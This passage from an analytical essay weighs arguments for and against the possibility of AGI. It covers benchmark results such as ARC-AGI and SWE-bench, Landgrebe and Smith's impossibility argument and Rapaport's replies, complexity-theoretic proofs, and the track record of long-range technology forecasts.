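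In 2019 Chollet wrote that the ARC test "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique", and for the next five years he was largely right. GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, scored about 5 per cent. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with much more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but said that o3 was not AGI and would probably score below 30 per cent on a harder version of the test.

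He was right about that too. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the tests, has since released two harder versions and publishes the scores below.

| Test | Released | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-4o, about 5% (2024) | Claude Opus 5, 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3, 3.0% (May 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (at release) | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

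ARC-AGI-2 uses grids like the original, with rules that are harder to combine. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them.

Someone who cited o3's 3 per cent in May 2025 as a limit of language models would have had to withdraw the claim about a year later. Chollet's new tests are consistent with the standard he set in 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, low scores on a new test count against AGI having arrived, and high scores on older tests do little to offset them. The standard is reasonable, although it is hard to say when people have searched long enough to conclude that no such tasks remain.

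GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it in two different harnesses. A harness is software that passes each state of the game to the model, returns the model's moves and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent in one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. But a sceptic who says that no machine can learn these games has to account for the higher score, because a model with its harness is also a machine.

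### What a high score proves

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and used six rules of grammar. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that this small experiment led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon.

Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with naming the *first-step fallacy*, the mistake of treating an early success as the first part of a continuous path to the final goal. In his 1965 report, Dreyfus wrote that if any movement towards a goal counts as progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the point again in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she denied that narrow skills lie on a continuum with general intelligence.

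Bar-Hillel had a numerical version, which he called the "80% fallacy", following some earlier researchers. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings if the program has only a dictionary. Suppose a better program determines the meaning of sixteen words and leaves three possible meanings for each of the other four. Only 81 renderings remain, and the job looks almost finished. But the neighbouring words don't settle the meaning of those four, and Bar-Hillel thought they would take many times the effort of all the rest.

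This is the sceptics' best answer to the scores in the table, and chess supports it. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess, which showed that a machine could become that good at chess without being most of the way to a thinking machine.

However, pointing out the fallacy doesn't rule out that a given success is a step towards the goal. The man in the tree has a skill that is useless above the top branch. Whether a language model is in his position depends on whether the same model also improves at things its makers weren't aiming at. Language models can translate, write programs and solve planning puzzles without a separate design for each, which Deep Blue and the 1954 translator could not. That is some evidence of generality, though it is little guide to how much further the method will go. Bar-Hillel also expected "a few percent" of ambiguities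 to remain beyond any conceivable effort, but that remainder shrank when researchers switched to programs that learn from large amounts of text.

A score can also misrepresent how well a model does the task being tested. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair 500 real faults in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. A perfect programmer might therefore have got no credit on about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

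Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, and remembered answers make it look better. So a sceptic can't correct the published scores just by lowering them, and neither side can tell from the scores alone how good the models are. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use flaws in benchmarks as part of a wider case against AGI. The flaws do weaken a claim that rests on one score, but they equally weaken a sceptic's claim that machines cannot do something because a model scored low on it.

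### Failures that go out of date

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the language researcher Samuel Bowman warned that his colleagues often cited old systems' failures as if they were current limits. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on sixteen programs that answered questions about a passage of text. When they added one distracting sentence to each passage, the programs' average score fell from 75 to 36 per cent. The experiment was good, but researchers kept citing it as evidence about language technology after much stronger programs had replaced those sixteen. Bowman feared that people who understated what systems could do would lose credibility, and that others would be unprepared for the harm that capable systems might cause. He was writing before the release of ChatGPT, when it was easier to assume that earlier failures still applied.

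*Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (2023) avoids this problem by giving the exact date on which its author tried each program. It also states that it includes only sentences that at least one program got wrong. Such a list shows that certain mistakes happened in March 2023, but not how common they were or whether the programs still make them.

A sceptic in late 2026 can find better-supported failures in AI agents, which are models that carry out a job by themselves, step by step, using other software. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's September 2026 report on the company's research automation. That figure leaves out the jobs that the agents never finished.

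Open-ended research is another weak point. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished AI research projects. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all of the engineering, including writing and running the experiments, but the scientists who had done the original projects rejected both results. A run with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the projects came out much the same. Two projects are a very small sample, and anyone who cites them in 2028 will need to check whether somebody has tried again with a later system.

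## Arguments that settle the matter in principle

Someone who cites the failures of today's AI agents has to check next year whether they still fail. A proof that AGI is impossible would not need rechecking. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, for example, so no future computer will find one by any method. Several writers claim to have an argument of this kind about AGI. They start from what intelligence is, or what computers are, so they don't need to show that any present machine performs badly. But if their premises cover only the methods people already know, the argument can become outdated when someone finds a new method, just as a list of failures can when someone builds a new machine.

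### A brain that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. By AGI they mean a machine that is at least as intelligent as a human being, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They think engineers will never match the general intelligence even of a crow. Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

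1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

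The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and most of the dispute is about the second and fourth.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a special sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Software with millions of lines of code is complicated but still a logic system. A complex system, such as an organism or a turbulent river, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings. Its parts affect one another, its behaviour depends on context, and even the list of variables needed to describe it changes over time. On this view, faster computers with larger memories would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained.

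Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible, although they also compare it to a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible for physical reasons. They mean their argument to cover every method, including "any other type of AI software that might be invented in the future".

### Ergodicity

Their main reason for thinking that nobody can model complex systems is that such systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic, roughly, if someone who follows a single case for long enough finds the same averages as someone who looks at a great many cases at once. In symbols, if X(*t*) is the quantity of interest at time *t*, and E[X] is its average over all the cases, then:

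(1/*T*) ∫ X(*t*) d*t* → E[X] as *T* grows, with the integral running from 0 to *T*

Dice behave like this. One person who rolls a die six thousand times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will six thousand people who roll once each.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps betting wins about half the time, and one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, so she typically loses about 5 per cent a round.

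The gap grows quickly. If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after a hundred rounds is about £13,150, but the middle player has 52 pence and only about one player in seven has made any money. A few big winners pull up the average, so someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge a single player's likely result.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself until its average error on a set of training examples is small. Statisticians can show that its error will probably stay small on new cases, provided they come from the same distribution as the old ones. But people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, so no sample of past behaviour can represent future behaviour, and a program that did well in training is not guaranteed to do well afterwards.

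This is a real weakness of machine learning, and engineers often run into it. But some non-ergodic processes can still be analysed mathematically, as a few lines of arithmetic were enough to work out what happens to both the crowd and the typical gambler. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simple enough for this but deny that real complex systems are. They therefore also need to show that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns for any machine to learn what matters, which doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity. Even without a guarantee of success, a machine may succeed, just as most people who learned to drive in Leeds manage to drive in Naples.

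In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines would fail a fair test, in which evaluators kept setting new problems and kept them out of the training data. They argue that machines can't cope with sequences they have never encountered. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture are awkward for this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and mathematics have fixed rules, which is how their book explains the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. That reply would save the theory but narrow the prediction to open-ended situations, such as conversation or looking after children, where it is much harder to agree on a score.

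### Known models and possible models

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, thinks the argument fails at both of its disputed steps. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) noticed how often the book qualifies its claims. According to the book, complex systems do not suit any "known type of mathematical model", and nobody can model the nervous system with any "existing form of mathematics". Newcomb had also used the word "known" in his case against the flying machine.

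Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert that there can't be a method for modelling complex systems, but that nearly all their evidence supports a different claim, that nobody has such a method at present.

They foresaw this objection. They answered that the missing mathematics would have to be an even greater advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had concluded it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either, yet their descendants invented it. He also notes that the book lists only three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he names three more, one of which researchers at Buffalo had used in AI for about forty years. The omission doesn't affect the main argument, but it is a reason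 to doubt that the authors surveyed every possible kind of model.

He asks for a proof like the one for the halting problem, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite as an example of mathematical impossibility. The problem is to write a program that can examine any program, along with its input, and report correctly whether it will ever stop. Suppose such a program existed. A programmer could then write a second program that uses the first to predict what the second will do when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. If the first program predicts that the second will stop, the second runs for ever, and if it predicts that the second will run for ever, the second stops. The first program is wrong either way, so no program can solve the problem. The proof doesn't depend on how the program is written, so it applies to every programming method. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable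 proof for models of complex systems.

They could make step 4 true by definition. Rapaport remarks that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict. But step 5 would then be much harder to establish, because they would have to show both that the brain is complex in this very strong sense and that intelligence requires the features that make it so. The details of a brain's blood flow, for example, may be impossible to predict and yet make no difference to how someone solves an equation.

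### Does a thinking machine have to copy a brain?

Rapaport's other main objection is to step 2. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means following the same internal steps, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Two programs may sort a list of names into the same order by different procedures. Most AI researchers, he says, want the results and don't mind how the machine gets them. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who observed in 1977 that people could fly although they did not understand feathers.

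Chess and Go programs beat people without emulating a human player, so step 2 is false for narrow tasks. Landgrebe and Smith would agree, since they apply the step only to general intelligence. But they need to explain why emulation becomes necessary once the tasks are varied enough.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the world is full of complex systems, and that a machine acting in it must be able to deal with them. Rapaport replies that people have to deal with them too. If coping with a complex world requires an adequate mathematical model, people can't do it. If it doesn't, a machine might also manage without one. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can respond suitably to a new situation without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. If so, the brain does this without a correct mathematical theory of its surroundings.

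Much of the disagreement is about how good a model has to be. For self-driving cars, the book requires the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport thinks this standard is far too high, because human drivers don't meet it either. Self-driving cars might cause some accidents that no person would and still be the better choice if there were fewer serious accidents overall. He also draws on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model leaves out most of the world, and that a thinker who left out nothing would be too overwhelmed to act.

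Landgrebe and Smith warn that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say next week. It is also a problem for weather forecasting, since two almost identical states of the atmosphere can lead to quite different weather two weeks later. But an AGI doesn't have to match a particular person. Identical twins soon have different thoughts, and both remain intelligent. Rapaport credits another Buffalo colleague, Stuart Shapiro, with the point that human intelligence covers a range, and that an AGI only has to fall somewhere within it.

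Landgrebe and Smith's definition requires only a machine that copes about as well as people do, not a perfect one. In the 2026 paper they also accept that partial models of complex systems exist, such as language models, which have learned mostly correct grammar, but they deny that any partial model could reproduce the brain's total behaviour. Whether AGI needs the total behaviour is again the question of step 2, and people can at least test how much partial models can do.

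One such test counted against Landgrebe and Smith's book. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation taken as a whole. Rapaport noted in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did this already, although he didn't think it understood anything it wrote. "Any given conversation" is a demanding standard, and a critic could still find conversations that such programs handle badly. But a reader of the book would not have expected them to get so far with the data that people had collected.

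Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible to a claim that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He does not offer a method that would achieve AGI. In 2023 he doubted that statistical learning would be enough by itself, and hoped that researchers could combine it with older programs that reason by explicit rules. His objections show that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved AGI impossible, but he doesn't claim that they show anything about whether it will arrive.

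### The brain as an existence proof

People who think AGI is possible also have an argument in principle. The human brain is a physical object, and it thinks, so no law of physics prevents a physical object from thinking. To extend this argument to computers, they often rely on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

The principle grew out of an older thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing reached separately in the 1930s. They held that a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer, can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a counterpart for physics, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could really exist. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal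 quantum computer that could.

Landgrebe and Smith set out their opponents' argument in three steps:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes over time according to the laws of physics.
3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes as precisely as anyone likes.

If all this is right, nothing in principle prevents a computer from doing what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they reject the reply that thinking involves something non-physical. They make three other replies.

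The first objection is that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. This is correct, but the argument requires only a machine that can reproduce whatever brain activity matters for thinking, not one that can simulate everything perfectly. That is why Turing, in his letter of 1951, was content to calculate what neurons would probably do. Nobody has proved this weaker claim either, but it would be false only if the brain depended on a physical process that no computer can even approximate, and nobody has found one.

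They reply, secondly, that even if the principle is true, a programmer would need to know the equation that governs the brain and the exact state it starts in. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes according to:

U(*t*) = *e*^(−*iHt*/ħ)

Here U(*t*) turns the system's starting state into its state at time *t*, ħ is a constant of nature, and *H*, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy. For a brain, *H* would have to cover roughly 10^26 interacting particles. A brain also exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so the programmer would have to include those too. Nobody can write down such an *H* or measure the starting state.

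They are surely right about that, and it is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle. But the state of the particles differs from person to person and changes every second within each person. People can still think, so intelligence can't depend on most of that detail. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much of it a builder could safely ignore.

The third reply is that an exact simulation of one brain would still not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process. That is true, but the person whose brain is simulated also follows a single path and can't predict an open environment, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. A simulation that coped as well as she does would meet the book's own definition of AGI.

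In these replies, Landgrebe and Smith concede that a complex system's behaviour is not uncomputable once somebody knows its dynamics. They object only that nobody can obtain that knowledge, and they call their position "in-practice unobtainability". On their account, an engineer who knew everything about a brain might well be able to simulate it, whereas even complete knowledge of physics would not let her build a perpetual motion machine. Unless they can prove that nobody will ever learn enough, they have described something that is not yet feasible rather than impossible.

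The human brain shows that about a kilogram and a half of matter can have human intelligence while using roughly as much power as a dim light bulb, so physical law doesn't forbid such a thing. But the brain is not a digital computer, so its existence doesn't show that a digital computer can do the same work. Nor does it show that people are clever enough to design a substitute, or that they will do it soon.

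### Gödel's theorem

An older argument, if it worked, would show that brains do something no computer can. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that, because of this result, no machine is equivalent to a human mind. He reasoned that a machine that proves theorems works by mechanical rules, so there is a true statement it can't prove, but a human mathematician who understands Gödel's method can construct that statement and see that it is true. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument at length from 1989 and inferred that the brain must use some physical process that computers can't simulate.

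Gödel's theorem covers every possible program of the relevant kind, including those nobody has written, so Lucas's argument from it isn't limited to known methods. Its weak point is the assumption that people are free from the limits the theorem places on machines. Turing considered the objection in 1950, before Lucas wrote, and replied that nobody had proved this. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who finds a question one machine can't answer correctly has outdone only that machine.

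The argument also assumes that the mathematician can see that the unprovable statement is true, but it is sure to be true only if the machine's rules are consistent. She may be confident of that for a simple set of axioms, but she has no way to check it for a program as large as a modern language model. The machine can usually prove that *if* its rules are consistent, the statement is true, and that may be as much as she can prove herself.

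Turing had gone further in his 1947 lecture, saying that theorems of this sort apply only to machines that never make mistakes and don't limit how intelligent a fallible machine might be. Mathematicians prove a great deal despite being fallible.

### Could a search find it?

If nobody can write down a model of the brain, an engineer might try to do without one. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model, by keeping the variations that worked. Machine learning also searches for a program that works instead of deriving one from a theory. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a simple neural network, if it is large enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as anyone wants. Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that this guarantees only that suitable settings exist, and that training may never reach them.

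van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that training never will, at any realistic cost. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, and so that human-like AI is possible in principle. What they deny is that anyone can find it by learning from examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each a pair made up of a situation and something a person might do in it, and her data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves a little like a human being. If *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation *s*, the program succeeds when:

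probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B_s* ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the chance that a random guess would look human. The extra term, ε(*n*), is the margin by which the program must beat guessing, and *n* is the length of the description of a situation, in binary digits. The margin only has to be at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*, so if *n* is 1,000 and *d* is 2, a margin of one in a million is enough. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must meet the same kind of minimum.

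Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. For example, when *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, whereas one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30.

The proof turns a puzzle already known to be hard into Dr Ingenia's task. The solver receives pairs of strings, *x* and *y*, and must decide whether a short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, given the usual assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution.

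Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, run her method several times, and test the best program on fresh pairs. If the program beat chance, the perfect predictor would have to exist, and if it didn't, the predictor almost certainly wouldn't exist. She could then quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so her method can't exist.

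Van Rooij and colleagues infer from this that AI systems built within the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys". Rapaport's complaint about known methods doesn't apply, because the proof covers every way of learning from examples. The problem is what the proof assumes about the examples.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof never uses the fact that the examples come from people. It requires a method that can learn from any source of pairs that a computer could generate efficiently, including sources designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is only one source, and it is highly structured. A person playing chess, for instance, nearly always makes a legal move. A method may still be able to learn human behaviour even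 if no method can learn from every source.

Guerzhoy shows that the theorem's proof would also rule out tasks machines can already do. He replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. The same steps then seem to prove that no machine can learn to label the photographs, which machines learned to do more than a decade ago. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, although a beginner could write a program to do this in a few minutes.

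Van Rooij and colleagues also say that their result is a lower bound, since real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia and so face a harder problem. Guerzhoy accepts that they made Dr Ingenia's task easier in several ways. But they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on any source, and they haven't shown that the task is easier overall.

A defender of the proof might argue that human behaviour does include the hard cases, because people can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because their working memory is too small. They can do more with pen and paper, but then they write down the intermediate steps, which make the task easier for a machine that has access to them. A machine could not predict messages that people had encrypted with a secret random key, but nobody would count that as a failure of intelligence.

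Guerzhoy thinks any successful proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that make a learning system pick up some patterns faster than others. Networks designed for images learn well from photographs because their structure suits photographs. Children learn to talk and behave like the people around them from fairly few examples, presumably because they are born with brains suited to the job. That is some evidence that a system with the right starting point can learn human behaviour. That starting point took a very long time to evolve, and Guerzhoy allows that engineers may never find an equivalent. He says he has not proved that the task is tractable.

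Language models are a further problem for van Rooij and colleagues, who infer from their theorem that existing systems fail even the very low standard they set for Dr Ingenia. A language model learns from much the same kind of pairs, with a stretch of text as the situation and the next word a person wrote as the behaviour. It predicts that word far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that their theorem is about how fast the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success with situations of one size doesn't refute it. But they have not worked out how complex a situation must be before learning fails, and without that figure the theorem can't show that AGI is beyond the limit.

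## Whether long-range technological forecasts can be trusted

Without a proof that AGI is impossible, predictions that it will never exist or that it will exist by 2040 are both long-range forecasts, meaning claims about what will exist ten or more years ahead. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can make such forecasts with certainty, because nobody can foresee a discovery in detail without making it.

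### Predicting the wheel

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He aimed the argument at Marxists and others who thought they had found the laws of history.

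The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper thought it convincing in itself that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A physicist who could write out next century's physics now would already know it, so it would be this century's physics. Popper also claimed to have a formal proof, published in 1982, that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The rough idea is that a machine has to do a calculation before it can report the answer, so it can't predict the answer any sooner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports his conclusion that no society can scientifically predict its own future state of knowledge.

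Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will soon invent the wheel. His companion asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, spokes and axle, and in doing so invents it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists this as one of four reasons MacIntyre gave for thinking human affairs unpredictable. The others are that people can't foresee some of their own decisions, that social life resembles a game in which players try to outguess one another, and that tiny accidents can change large outcomes. MacIntyre still accepted that people can make modest predictions, and thought nobody could live well without being able to plan.

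Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know and nobody knows yet, then nobody has it now, but this doesn't show that there will be any. Similarly, a professor could tell his class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The writer would happily bet that the future holds many surprises, but he bases that bet on past experience rather than logic.

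He also mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. This example matters more for forecasts about machines, because it shows that people can predict that a problem will be solved without solving it themselves. MacIntyre's Stone Age man could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy stones without describing a wheel. Most definitions of AGI are based on what the machine can do, so a forecaster doesn't need a design for one. But without a design she can't tell how many discoveries are still missing, so she has little idea when it might arrive. Popper's argument is therefore a better reason to distrust the dates in such forecasts than to reject the forecasts altogether.

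It also does not rule out conditional predictions, that if one thing happens, another will follow. Most predictions in science are of this kind. Astronomers predict eclipses by combining conditional laws with the present positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Popper held that this works over long periods only in systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, like the solar system but unlike human society. A physical law can also limit technologies that nobody has thought of yet. However rockets are designed in 2200, each gram that escapes the Earth from its surface will need the 15,180 calories that Bickerton calculated.

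Trends are less dependable than laws. Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful, but he pointed out that they can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to human thought. By 1909 he was predicting that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

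### Scoring old forecasts

Adams's forecast failed, but other old forecasts came true, and listing examples of either kind proves little. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, because his employer, Open Philanthropy, relied on such forecasts when choosing what to fund. He found that most existing arguments on the question were purely anecdotal, and his main conclusion was that we can learn surprisingly little from the record of past forecasts.

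Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and the data needed to check the precise ones may no longer exist. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were and usually had little to gain by being right. Hardly any studies were designed to show what made some forecasts better than others.

The forecasts also usually have no baseline to be compared with. Suppose that in 1970 one person correctly predicted that computers in 2000 would be faster, smaller and cheaper, while another predicted ten surprising inventions and got three right. The second may still have been the better forecaster, because anyone could have matched the first by extending a trend.

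*The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, is one of the most famous collections of long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, chose it as an early test case. The book lists a hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright published the verdicts of a panel of judges, who counted about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener didn't define "very likely", but if they meant a probability of around 80 per cent, they were about right on computers and much too confident on everything else.

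Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, of the United States Army Research Laboratory, got a more encouraging result in 2018. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and asked experts to score them. The experts judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and more accurate for technologies that gather or process information than for those with mainly physical effects, such as weapons and armour.

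Both studies found that information technology was easier to forecast, probably because computing became cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. That trend helps somewhat in predicting how much computing power a million dollars will buy in 2036. It helps less in predicting what programs will do with that power, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs or whether that is all that is missing.

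A commenter on *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a forum discussion of Muehlhauser's article, complained that people keep asking whether long-range forecasting works as if there were a single answer, when it trivially works in some cases and trivially fails in others. Astronomers know there will be a total eclipse of the Sun on 14 September 2099, but nobody knows which towns will have clear skies. A forecast about AGI is more like a forecast of those skies than of the eclipse, though Muehlhauser's scoring problems make it hard to say how much more.

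### Turing's fifty years and Simon's twenty

Turing's 1950 forecast is unusually easy to score because he gave a date, a test and a pass mark. He believed that by about 2000 a computer would play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling it from a human.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They were right 27 per cent of the time, far below Turing's 70 per cent. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators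 36 per cent of the time, so they were right 64 per cent of the time, which is still below 70.

Turing's pass mark now looks rather low. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns a user's remarks back into questions, fooled 23 per cent of the interrogators in the same experiment, only seven points short of the mark. People's expectations of AI in 2025 may explain some of this. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, some interrogators took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too bad to be a modern AI.

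The event Turing predicted happened, but late. In 2014 a program that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a contest in London, although strange answers are easier to excuse in a child writing in a second language. Turing's date was 14 years too early if that contest counts, and as much as 25 years too early, half the length of his forecast, if it doesn't. His estimate of the storage needed was much further off, at least for the models that passed in 2025. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 digits, some 6,500 times the 10^9 he thought would be enough.

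Turing was more cautious in a BBC discussion in 1952, when he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance in a match with no questions barred. If a machine wins such a match before 2052, that forecast will have been too pessimistic, although his earlier one was too optimistic. He also expected that by 2000 people could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted. People did speak that way in 2000, and others disagreed, but Turing hadn't specified how much disagreement would make his forecast wrong.

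In 1965, Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work that a man can do. By 1985 they could do only a small part of it, and no machine in 2026 can do everything that a plumber does in an old house. Simon had helped write some of the AI programs of his day and knew them as well as anyone, but he still underestimated how far they were from doing all human work.

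We can infer almost nothing about the size of one forecasting error from the size of another, so the delay in his chess forecast is not a reliable guide to when his 1965 forecast might come true. The chess forecast came true after forty years instead of ten. If the 1965 forecast were late by the same factor of four, it would come true in 2045, which is close to some current estimates, but that would be a coincidence.

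### Dates for machines as capable as people

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at a larger sample of 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI as capable as a human being, and more than a third of those dates were between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Recent predictions also looked much like older ones that had already failed, so Armstrong and Sotala saw little reason to trust them more.

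A forecaster could reasonably keep predicting for a time that a technology is twenty years away, though this sounds absurd. If the chance of success is 3.4 per cent in every year, the point at which success becomes more likely than not is always about twenty years ahead. But the forecaster can't reasonably ignore the failures for ever, since they should gradually lower the estimate of that annual chance, as they do under the rule of succession.

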